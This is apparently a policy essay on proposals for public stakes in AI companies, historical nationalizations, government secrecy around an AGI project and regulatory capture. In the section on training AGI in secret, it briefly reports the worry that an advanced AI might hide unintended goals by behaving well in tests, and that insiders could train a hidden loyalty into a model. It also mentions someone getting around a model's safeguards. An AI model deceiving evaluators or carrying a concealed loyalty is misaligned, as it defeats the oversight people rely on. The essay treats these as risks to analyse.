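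Sanders argues that the public should share AI's profits because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, and that Americans should be able to slow AI down. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. A 5 per cent dividend on $7 trillion would pay every American a little over $1,000 a year.

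President Trump has a smaller, voluntary arrangement in mind. He described public stakes in AI companies as "almost" a "partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), companies would donate the shares, and industry sources expect stakes of between 1 and 5 per cent. The idea came partly from OpenAI. Altman had pitched it privately to officials before Sanders went public, and OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund in April.

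In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.5 billion at the June valuation. Moon (2026) adds in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wants other leading AI companies to do the same. Altman's stated reason is that Americans should share in AI's gains. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI might also want Trump's friendship or government contracts.

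Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government wait for the AI companies to fail, then buy them. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because models lose their value within months and free Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind. The government would turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Buying failed companies would be far cheaper than buying healthy ones. OpenAI would cost about $85 billion if it lost 90 per cent of its June value, and a purchase from willing sellers would raise no Fifth Amendment problem. But Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to make AI useful, and they call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial, so their plan would not create a government AGI project.

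None of these proposals is close to taking effect. Congress has not passed Senator Sanders's bill, and he says in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan. OpenAI's talks with the administration were "very preliminary" at the start of July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not held any. Schneier and Sanders have proposed their plan only in an essay, and the companies they want to rescue have not collapsed.

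### Objections to public stakes

In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) make the legal case against the senator's plan. They cite a colleague's argument that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. Opponents could also argue that it is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If opponents won on either point, the public would have to pay for its shares or do without them. Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that a company could freely donate shares to a government that decides its contracts, permits and antitrust cases.

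Their broader objection is that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. Officials might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the public's shares, or might favour those companies when awarding contracts. This could happen even with quite small stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A government with such a stake would lose money if it delayed a dangerous model, and the annual cheques in the senator's plan would give voters the same interest in rapid growth. That would work against the plan's other purpose of letting the public slow AI down.

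Huddleston and DeHaven also warn that governments are bad at picking winners, and ask what would have happened if Washington had invested in Yahoo or MySpace. This is a strong objection to buying two or three companies in 2027, since others may well lead the field by 2045. It is weaker against a fund that holds half of every large AI company, because the government would not be choosing among them. Even that fund would miss companies that emerged later, unless Congress applied the tax to them too.

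The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worries more about how politicians would use their power. It cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' answers about politics. A change of government would not remove this danger, because the new president would inherit the shares and could press for different answers.

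The ways of ending public ownership vary as much as the ways of starting it.

| Form of public ownership | What starting it would take | How a later government could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of every large AI company | An act of Congress that survives a court challenge | Pass another act, then sell trillions of dollars of shares over several years |
| Donated stakes of 1–5 per cent | Agreements with the companies, and probably an act of Congress | Sell the shares, perhaps within months |
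| Public laboratories bought after a crash | Money from Congress and willing sellers | Sell them, or cut their budgets until the staff leave |

The senator's fund might be the hardest for a new government to abolish, because millions of people would receive money from it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the payments have continued under governors of both parties, although politicians often fight over their size. A public laboratory would not have millions of recipients to defend it, and it would need a new budget every year.

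### How governments gave back railways and steel

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took control of the railways because they could not move enough troops and supplies. Congress had given him the legal authority to do so, which Truman later lacked, in a 1916 army spending law. The companies kept their property and shareholders. In 1918 Congress promised them a yearly rent based on their average earnings over three years, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

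Railway unions wanted the government to buy the railways. Congress, which the Republicans had won in the 1918 elections, refused, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, while Wilson was still president. The 26 months of federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion, largely because income from fares and freight did not cover higher wages and the promised rents. Congress also guaranteed the companies' earnings for another six months. The handover was fairly simple because the law already required it, the owners had never lost their title, and the tracks and most of the workers were still there.

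British steel moved between public and private ownership for much longer. A Labour government nationalized the main companies in February 1951 and lost an election that October. In 1953 the Conservatives passed a law to sell the companies, but the sales took about ten years, partly because Labour had promised to renationalize the industry. The state still owned one of the largest companies when Labour returned to power in 1964, and in 1967 Labour nationalized the fourteen largest. Britain had nationalized, sold and renationalized most of the industry within sixteen years, two years less than the baseline case lasts.

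The first sale was possible because the 1951 takeover had left the companies' names and managers in place, so the government could sell them one at a time. In 1967 Labour merged them into the British Steel Corporation, which stayed public for 21 years. The merger was only part of the reason it stayed public so long. A Conservative government also chose to keep it in the early 1970s, and few investors would have wanted it during the slump that followed. It lost nearly £1.8 billion in 1979–80 and cut most of its jobs before Margaret Thatcher's government sold it for about £2.5 billion in 1988.

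The government intervened again in April 2025, when Jingye, the Chinese company that owned the Scunthorpe steelworks, was preparing to close Britain's last two blast furnaces. The furnaces would have been very hard to restart once cold. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the plant while Jingye remained its owner. The steelworks had been privately owned for decades, but the state still took control once ministers thought the country needed the furnaces.

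American law would probably slow this cycle down. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass or repeal a nationalization within a year or two. In the United States, a repeal would need approval from the House, the Senate and normally the president. The same requirement would make public ownership harder to create. Even without a repeal, a president hostile to public ownership could run the company badly.

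### Staff who leave and models that age

Much of what a government buys in an AI company won't last as long as blast furnaces or railway tracks, which can be used for decades. The chips last about four years, the models can be out of date within months, and the researchers may leave whenever they like. Suppose the government buys a laboratory in 2027, a later government sells it in 2035, and 15 per cent of the remaining original staff leave each year. By the sale, only about 27 per cent of the original staff would still be there, the original chips would be gone, and the original models would be worth little, so the buyer would be paying for whatever the government had built in the meantime.

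Staff might leave much faster than that. Schneier and Sanders propose aligning salaries with the civil service and letting dissatisfied researchers go elsewhere. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, enforces almost no noncompete agreements, and former OpenAI employees have already founded a competitor, Anthropic. If enough people left a public laboratory to start private ones, the field would return to private hands even if nobody repealed the nationalization. The government could prevent this by matching private pay, buying the new companies too, or banning private research at the frontier, but each of those policies would also have to survive five elections.

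Because AI technology ages quickly, private companies could replace a declining public AI laboratory within a few years, provided the law still allowed them to. Britain could not rebuild a steel industry so quickly. A bad nationalization would therefore do the most lasting damage if it came with a legal monopoly.

If AI systems do most AI research by the early 2040s, a laboratory's value will lie mainly in its model weights and chips, and losing staff will matter less. A government that took over a company then could keep much more of what it had bought than one that did so in 2027. It would also pay a much higher price, because investors would recognize this too.

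### Control without ownership

The government has meanwhile gained influence over AI companies it does not own. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

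Rozenshtein thinks the legality of such an order would have depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, it would be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making a company express values it rejects. But the threat could work without a court ruling. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

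Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. Hegseth instead declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already noticed the contradiction between calling a supplier a risk and calling its product essential to national defence. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and the company filed two lawsuits.

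The courts then disagreed. A judge in San Francisco blocked the wider ban in late March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). This left Anthropic able to work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic won another ruling in August, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected, and the Washington case was still open. Meanwhile, The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

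The restriction on Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public, had an even less certain legal basis. In 2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily limit access to the model because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted them. The officials published no evidence, and Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that the White House, intelligence agencies, Amazon and Anthropic improvised the decision, and that nobody had clear authority to make it.

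The Cairo Review expects government control to deepen in stages, from reporting rules to conditions on release and then to secure facilities and government-directed work. It thinks a takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or there was a crisis. So far, control has grown less steadily. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump cancelled the order in 2025, but the Commerce Department's AI testing centre survived under a new name. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. It is voluntary, though executives reportedly believe the government expects them to comply.

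Early government access to new models has outlasted one change of party, while the rules around it have changed several times. Two administrations are too few to establish a pattern, but both the access and the rule changes are likely to continue. Every president will want to know what the most capable AI systems can do, and a president can alter informal controls without compensating anyone, finding a buyer or winning a vote in Congress. Over eighteen years, an AI company might have to accept military uses under one president that the next one forbids.

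Informal control is therefore likely to last longer than public ownership as a general practice, but its terms would change more often. Rozenshtein argues that Congress itself should set the rules for military AI. A law could also specify who may delay a model's release, on what evidence and for how long. Such a law would be much harder to get than another informal agreement, but a new president could not cancel it alone.

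## What would two decades of secrecy do to the project?

The government would want to keep some of the AI companies' work secret, whether it owned the companies or only directed them. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model for almost nothing. If China were two years behind and stole both the best American model and the methods used to train it, most of the lead could disappear in weeks.

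*America's Superintelligence Project* argues that such thefts already happen. Insiders told Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote it, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The Harrises think China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed and then sabotage the American project.

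Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews. The public cases the Harrises list include emails meant to trick OpenAI's staff and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, but not the theft of a leading model's weights. The lack of such a case proves little either way, since a successful thief would have no reason to announce the theft and the victim might never notice it.

The Harrises also warn that nobody can add security at the last minute, because secure data centres and trustworthy parts take years to obtain. A project with eighteen years to prepare could have both in time, but it would have to keep its secrets much longer than the Manhattan Project did.

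### Weights, methods and existence

A model's weights are the easiest secret to keep because they are a large file that a project can store on a few closely guarded machines, and because each version soon goes out of date.

Methods are harder to protect. Researchers remember them when they change jobs, and a rival can discover them independently. Google faced this problem in 2026, when its researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the researchers consulted the US government and then published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people check a claim without learning the method behind it. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*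 (2026), one version of the central step needed at most 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer.

About two months later, Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published his own method. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes a method that uses about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney, who had made the original discovery at Google, was not surprised (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). Google had published a related trick for multiplication four months before the proof, and Schrottenloher saw the connection. Gidney thinks that announcing a secret also draws people to the problem, and that they work better once they know a solution exists. Gidney would now publish openly.

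Secrets in quantum circuit design are unusually hard to keep because anyone with the right training can work on it cheaply. By comparison, rivals might need much longer to match an AI method that took a billion dollars of failed experiments to find.

Yearly budget votes and huge data centres would make a project's existence almost impossible to hide. Even in wartime, secrecy itself helped reveal the atomic bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, traces this silence to the physicists themselves. In 1939, before the United States had a bomb programme, Leo Szilard had urged his colleagues to withhold their results.

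The project would have a better chance of hiding its progress than its facilities, because outsiders could count its buildings without knowing what its latest model could do.

### The odds of keeping a secret until 2045

If a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has a 40 per cent chance of lasting eighteen years, the same as the project's own chance of survival at that yearly risk. The yearly risk of a leak could easily be higher.

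| Yearly chance of a leak | Chance of lasting 3 years | Chance of lasting 18 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 61% | 5% |
| 20% | 51% | 2% |
| 30% | 34% | 0.2% |

If a secret has a 15 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting through a three-year race, but only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting from 2027 to 2045. The yearly risk would have to fall to about 3.8 per cent to give it an even chance of lasting those eighteen years. Nobody knows the true figure for an AI project, but 15 per cent isn't unreasonably high. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the first test, despite the Army's guards and censors.

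The yearly risk of a leak would probably rise over time, because people who leave a project still know what they learned there. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret in 2027, and each year 150 people leave and 150 newcomers replace them. If everyone who has ever known the secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any given year, the combined risk would start at about 10 per cent a year and reach about 30 per cent by the eighteenth year. The secret would have a 71 per cent chance of lasting three years but only a 2 per cent chance of lasting eighteen.

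Most of the project's secrets would not need to last that long. If a training method matters for three years before a better one replaces it, and 15 per cent of secrets leak each year, the project would keep about six in ten of its methods secret for as long as it needed to. Losing the others would shrink its lead but not eliminate it, so secrecy could still be worthwhile for recent work. Leaks are mainly a problem for plans that would fail if a rival learned in 2035 what the project had known since 2027.

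### Why secrecy rarely ends on time

Officials often keep information secret long after it has lost its value, and American law sometimes encourages them to. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely release. Unlike most government secrets, restricted data does not need an official to classify it. It is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen one of its documents. Lawyers came to call it "born secret".

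Wellerstein describes how nuclear secrecy began as a wartime emergency measure and became permanent. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to release more information, but the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and Fuchs's confession in 1950 strengthened his opponents. Both events showed that secrecy had failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, yet Washington responded with more secrecy. An AGI project might react to its first serious leak in the same way.

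No court has settled how far the government can enforce the rule against private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information.

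A born-secret rule for AI would reach much further into ordinary life. Few people had a commercial reason to study bomb design in 1946, but the methods that make a leading model more capable also improve translation software and search engines. If Congress restricted all information on how to train AI above some level of ability, a student who thought of a better algorithm could break the law by posting it online. As computers improved, the law would cover more people unless Congress kept raising the threshold.

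Even without such a rule, officials have good reason to classify too much, because they may lose their careers for releasing a damaging document but usually face no penalty for classifying a harmless one. A commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that some two million government employees and another million people in industry could classify information. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public never sees. It recommended a law under which most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them, and argued that officials would protect the important secrets better if they had fewer to protect. Congress never passed that law. If it had, the secrets of 2027 would have come up for review in 2037, well before the end of the project.

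Wartime patent rules show how a procedure can favour secrecy even when officials act in good faith. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose inventions that might help an enemy. Gross (2022) explains in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that reviewers from four agencies examined the applications, and one agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret. All four had to agree before the office could lift the order early, a process that took two to six months. An official at the time admitted that the natural tendency was to "play it safe".

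The Patent Office lifted most of the secrecy orders together on 30 November 1945, because the war was over. By the end of the year fewer than 800 of about 11,200 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions. An AGI project would have no event like the end of the war until 2045, so its officials would have to keep deciding case by case whether to lift secrecy. Congress extended the patent rules to peacetime in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force, although officials now use it on only about one application in 5,000.

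Secrecy also affects who can object to a project's decisions. Researchers need a security clearance to see classified work, and the government can withdraw it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, lost his clearance in 1954. The hearing board thought he was loyal, but his past associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb both counted against him. He could still speak in public but could no longer see the evidence his former colleagues were arguing about. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that a civil service appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

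An AI researcher who thought the project's latest model was dangerous would face the same problem. A researcher inside the project who objected could lose their clearance and with it their job. Outsiders would not know enough to object to anything specific. Over eighteen years most of the founding staff would leave, and those already inside would decide who could replace them.

Even presidents can be slow to learn about a secret project. Harry Truman had been vice-president for almost three months when Roosevelt died in April 1945, and he received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb thirteen days later. The baseline case would leave time for several changes of president.

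### What secrecy costs in later inventions

Gross's study is also one of the best attempts to measure how much secrecy damages research. During the war the Patent Office ordered about one in 25 applications to be kept secret. At the height of the programme, the share was more than half in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross studied companies and other patent owners that had been inventing before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. He compared their patents before and after the war according to how often they had received such orders.

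Patent owners with a larger share of secret inventions were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small patent owners and for those without a government research contract. Some may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead. Gross doubts that this explains most of the result, because larger companies should then have reacted more strongly.

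Longer secrecy also seems to have led to fewer follow-on inventions. Secrecy kept inventions from 1940 and 1941 off the public record for about two and a half years longer than normal, but added almost no delay for those from 1945. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) compares the 1945 patents with secret patents filed in 1940, using a figure from an earlier version of the study. More citations suggest more follow-on inventions, because a citation shows that a later invention is closely related.

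The policy did keep information out of print. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until the war ended. But Gross measured what the public could read, so this evidence doesn't show what Soviet spies had copied.

Wartime research was unusual, and de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime. They found 2,542 American patent applications from 1982 to 2000 that the government had made secret and later released. Because people could not cite inventions they had never heard of, the researchers counted citations to older public patents that the secret inventions had built on. They compared 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 that had led to published inventions, matching the two groups by technology, year and the number of citations received before the secrecy order.

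While an order was in force, the older patents in the secret group led to 40 per cent fewer new inventions than the others. The shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders, which lasted 4.1 years on average. Officials did not choose inventions at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences that the matching missed. Some later work may also have become secret and so not been counted. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar drop among companies outside the defence industry, so uncounted secret work is less likely to explain the whole effect.

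Neither study is enough to predict what an AGI project would lose, because both covered individual secret inventions in fields where most research stayed open. A project that hid nearly everything might lose more, because outsiders would have little to build on. But it might lose less if it employed most of the people able to improve its methods. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, the closest match to what an AGI project would produce, because they were so different from the rest.

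A project could reduce the loss by publishing older work on a fixed schedule. If it released each method after three years, for example, outsiders in 2045 would have fifteen years of research to build on. Rivals would have it too, but by the leak calculation they would probably have learned much of it anyway.

### The code that two groups found

A secret can lose its value without leaking. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier or some other secure route. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that sharing a key beforehand was in principle unnecessary. A recipient could publish a key that anyone could use to lock a message, which only the recipient could then unlock. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical way to do this in 1973, and his colleague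 Malcolm Williamson soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel.

GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but not the public. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the system now called RSA, which was essentially the one Cocks had found. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then its scientists had kept the idea secret for 27 years, although outside researchers had published it after six.

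GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first but does not seem to have used it much in those years, partly because computers were slow. Diffie and Hellman, who published their work, also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The GCHQ papers released in 1997 contain nothing equivalent. Other people then spent years trying to break the published systems, which is how users learned to trust them. By the mid-1990s companies were building public-key cryptography into web browsers so that people could shop online.

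GCHQ's job was to protect British communications and read foreign ones, not to support online commerce, and publication gave Britain's adversaries better codes too. Secrets about methods can also last longer than this one did. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. A similar discovery made in 2027 might stay out of the open literature until 2043.

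AI will probably shorten these delays, because a company can set thousands of AI agents to work on a problem as soon as it suspects that a solution exists. If so, the delay for an AGI project's best ideas may be closer to the one for Google's quantum circuits than to the one for IBM's attack.

### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the makers of AGI to hide how capable it is for at least some months. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that they should not.

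Secrecy would make safety problems harder to find. An advanced AI might have goals its developers did not intend, and it might hide them by behaving well in tests. If the project is secret, only a small group chosen by its leaders can look for signs of this. The group will be short of time, and its members may all share the same mistaken assumptions. Hundreds of capable researchers elsewhere could not check the argument that the system was safe, because they would not know the system existed.

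Google's quantum paper gives a small example of the errors outsiders can catch. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff describes how a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan discovered that the first version of Google's zero-knowledge proof would accept false claims. The team used it to "prove" that a quantum computer could break the code without performing any of the essential operations. Google fixed the fault in April 2026. Its own experts had missed it, but Ryan's team found it within weeks because Google had published the checking software.

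Secrecy could also concentrate power. Whoever commanded a secret AGI could use it to plan, persuade, write software and find weaknesses in other people's computers, and neither Congress nor the courts would know there was anything to restrain. Forethought adds that if there were only one project, someone inside it could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training to serve one person or faction, because fewer independent experts would be able to detect it.

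In a 2024 article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball asked AI companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do, what goals and rules the companies train them to follow, and why they consider them safe. They also asked for whistleblower protections. Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish weights. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from his group, includes its own openness rules.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that even this much disclosure is dangerous. If the project announced that it had automated AI research, China would know when to steal the weights or attack the data centres. Every rival would also learn that such automation is possible, and Gidney thinks knowing that something can be done is sometimes most of the help a researcher needs. Supporters could add that the government can get criticism without publicity by giving clearances to several independent teams of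 reviewers. That would help with safety, provided the reviewers could report to Congress as well as to the project's managers. It would do less to limit the concentration of power, because the same government would decide who kept a clearance.

In the baseline case, the two sides could agree about most of the period. Kokotajlo has the stronger case early on, because for years the project would have nothing decisive to steal and outside safety research would have time to build up. The two sides would conflict over the last year or two, when a theft, a hidden fault or a hidden loyalty would do the most harm. Settling the rules for that period in advance would be easier than leaving them to managers who had spent their careers in a secret organisation.

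### The cryptography pause of 2026

The American government is already trying to restrict one kind of AI research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

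Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, gives more detail from two unnamed sources. Anthropic had been holding back since October, Google had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA was also considering measures that looked permanent, under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

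In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they did not mention a pause.

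Goldwasser, who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, would treat publication and research differently. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should delay disclosing a weakness while people repair their systems. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But a pause in research also stops friendly researchers from learning which systems need repair. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser's doubt that a few laboratories can contain such discoveries.

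Altman said the government was right to control code-breaking research because it is important to national security. But the security expert Christopher Soghoian called the effort a nationalization of AI-enabled encryption research and expects it to fail, because foreign companies can do the same work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters.

One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working at full speed, the pause could have erased about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. Geo News also reports that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own findings if the government classified them. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so a general clearance rule for AGI research would affect far more people.

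Officials and companies kept AI's discoveries in cryptography only partly secret for months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), rumours spread before the official warning, and some people wrongly claimed that AI had already cracked encryption. Much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had only guessed, correctly, that the laboratories were withholding major results. A secret AGI project would attract the same kind of speculation for much longer, and foreign governments might act on exaggerated rumours.

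VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government's handling of the encryption problem was sensible. He may well be right, but voters and most members of Congress had no way to judge.

Secrecy about these weaknesses can end once most organisations have moved to newer encryption that does not share them, because publishing the weaknesses will then do much less harm. Banks, governments and software companies are making this change now, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The methods for building AGI, however, may never become safe to publish, because nobody can replace the world's computers with ones that are unable to run it. If the NSA's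 proposed rules become the model for an AGI project, Congress would need to set an expiry date for them.

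## Who would control the agency by the time AI becomes decisive?

The managers of a secret AGI project would have a large say in who got a clearance, which companies won contracts and what Congress learned. Those powers would matter far more in 2045 than in 2027. If the government founded the agency early, the people in charge when AI became decisive might be those who had gained influence over it while few outsiders cared.

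### How early supporters could keep control

According to this argument, contractors that sell the agency chips and data centres, members of Congress whose districts get the jobs, and the agency's own staff would benefit immediately in 2027. They would follow its rules, budget and appointments most closely. Most other people would have little reason to follow the agency, because its AI would be no better than what companies already sold.

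Over the next decade these groups would grow closer. Former officials would work for the contractors, and members of Congress who wanted agency money for their districts would seek seats on its oversight committees. Congress might expand the agency's powers a little at a time. When decisive capabilities arrived in 2045, the same groups would already control the agency, and it would be too late for outsiders to gain a say.

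All of this is plausible, but contractors can lose contracts and members of Congress can lose elections. The early groups would have to keep their influence for eighteen years and also use it against the public's interests.

A public agency is captured when it serves the interests of a company, faction or official rather than its public purpose. Four groups might capture an AGI agency.

| Who captures the agency | What they want | How they could steer it |
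| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors | Profitable contracts and few competitors | Supply its technical advice, hire its officials, and help write requirements that only they can meet |
| Legislators | Jobs and spending in their states | Write sites and suppliers into law |
| Staff | Larger budgets and work on methods they already know | Control hiring and what outsiders learn |
| The president | Personal or party advantage | Replace its leaders and give them orders |

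The president is the hardest case to judge. Voters elect presidents partly to direct agencies, so a president who changes the project's priorities has not necessarily captured it. But using the project's AI to spy on political opponents would be capture, because no lawful purpose of the agency would require it.

### How to tell whether an agency is captured

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions, while each voter loses too little from the regulation to bother learning about it.

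If ten contractors overcharged a $100 billion-a-year project by 5 per cent and split the extra $5 billion equally, each would gain $500 million a year, while the average American would lose about $15. A gain that size would pay for a very large lobbying operation.

Stigler's evidence included state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks and where railways carried goods over long distances, over which trucks competed less well.

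Stigler also thought that industries would usually rather have protection from new competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. By that reasoning, leading AI companies might care less about the project's contracts than about any power it had to decide who else could train advanced models.

An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler claimed too much by saying that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to how his followers used evidence. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary does not prove that the beneficiary arranged the rule.

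Carpenter and Moss also discuss a much-quoted letter from 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". This closely resembles the worry about an early AGI agency. But it was a prediction by one person with a stake in the outcome, and it is not evidence that the commission later behaved that way.

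To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss would require a critic to define the public interest clearly enough that others could dispute the definition. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and caused an appreciable part of it. An agency that drifts or makes mistakes that happen to help a company is not captured under their test.

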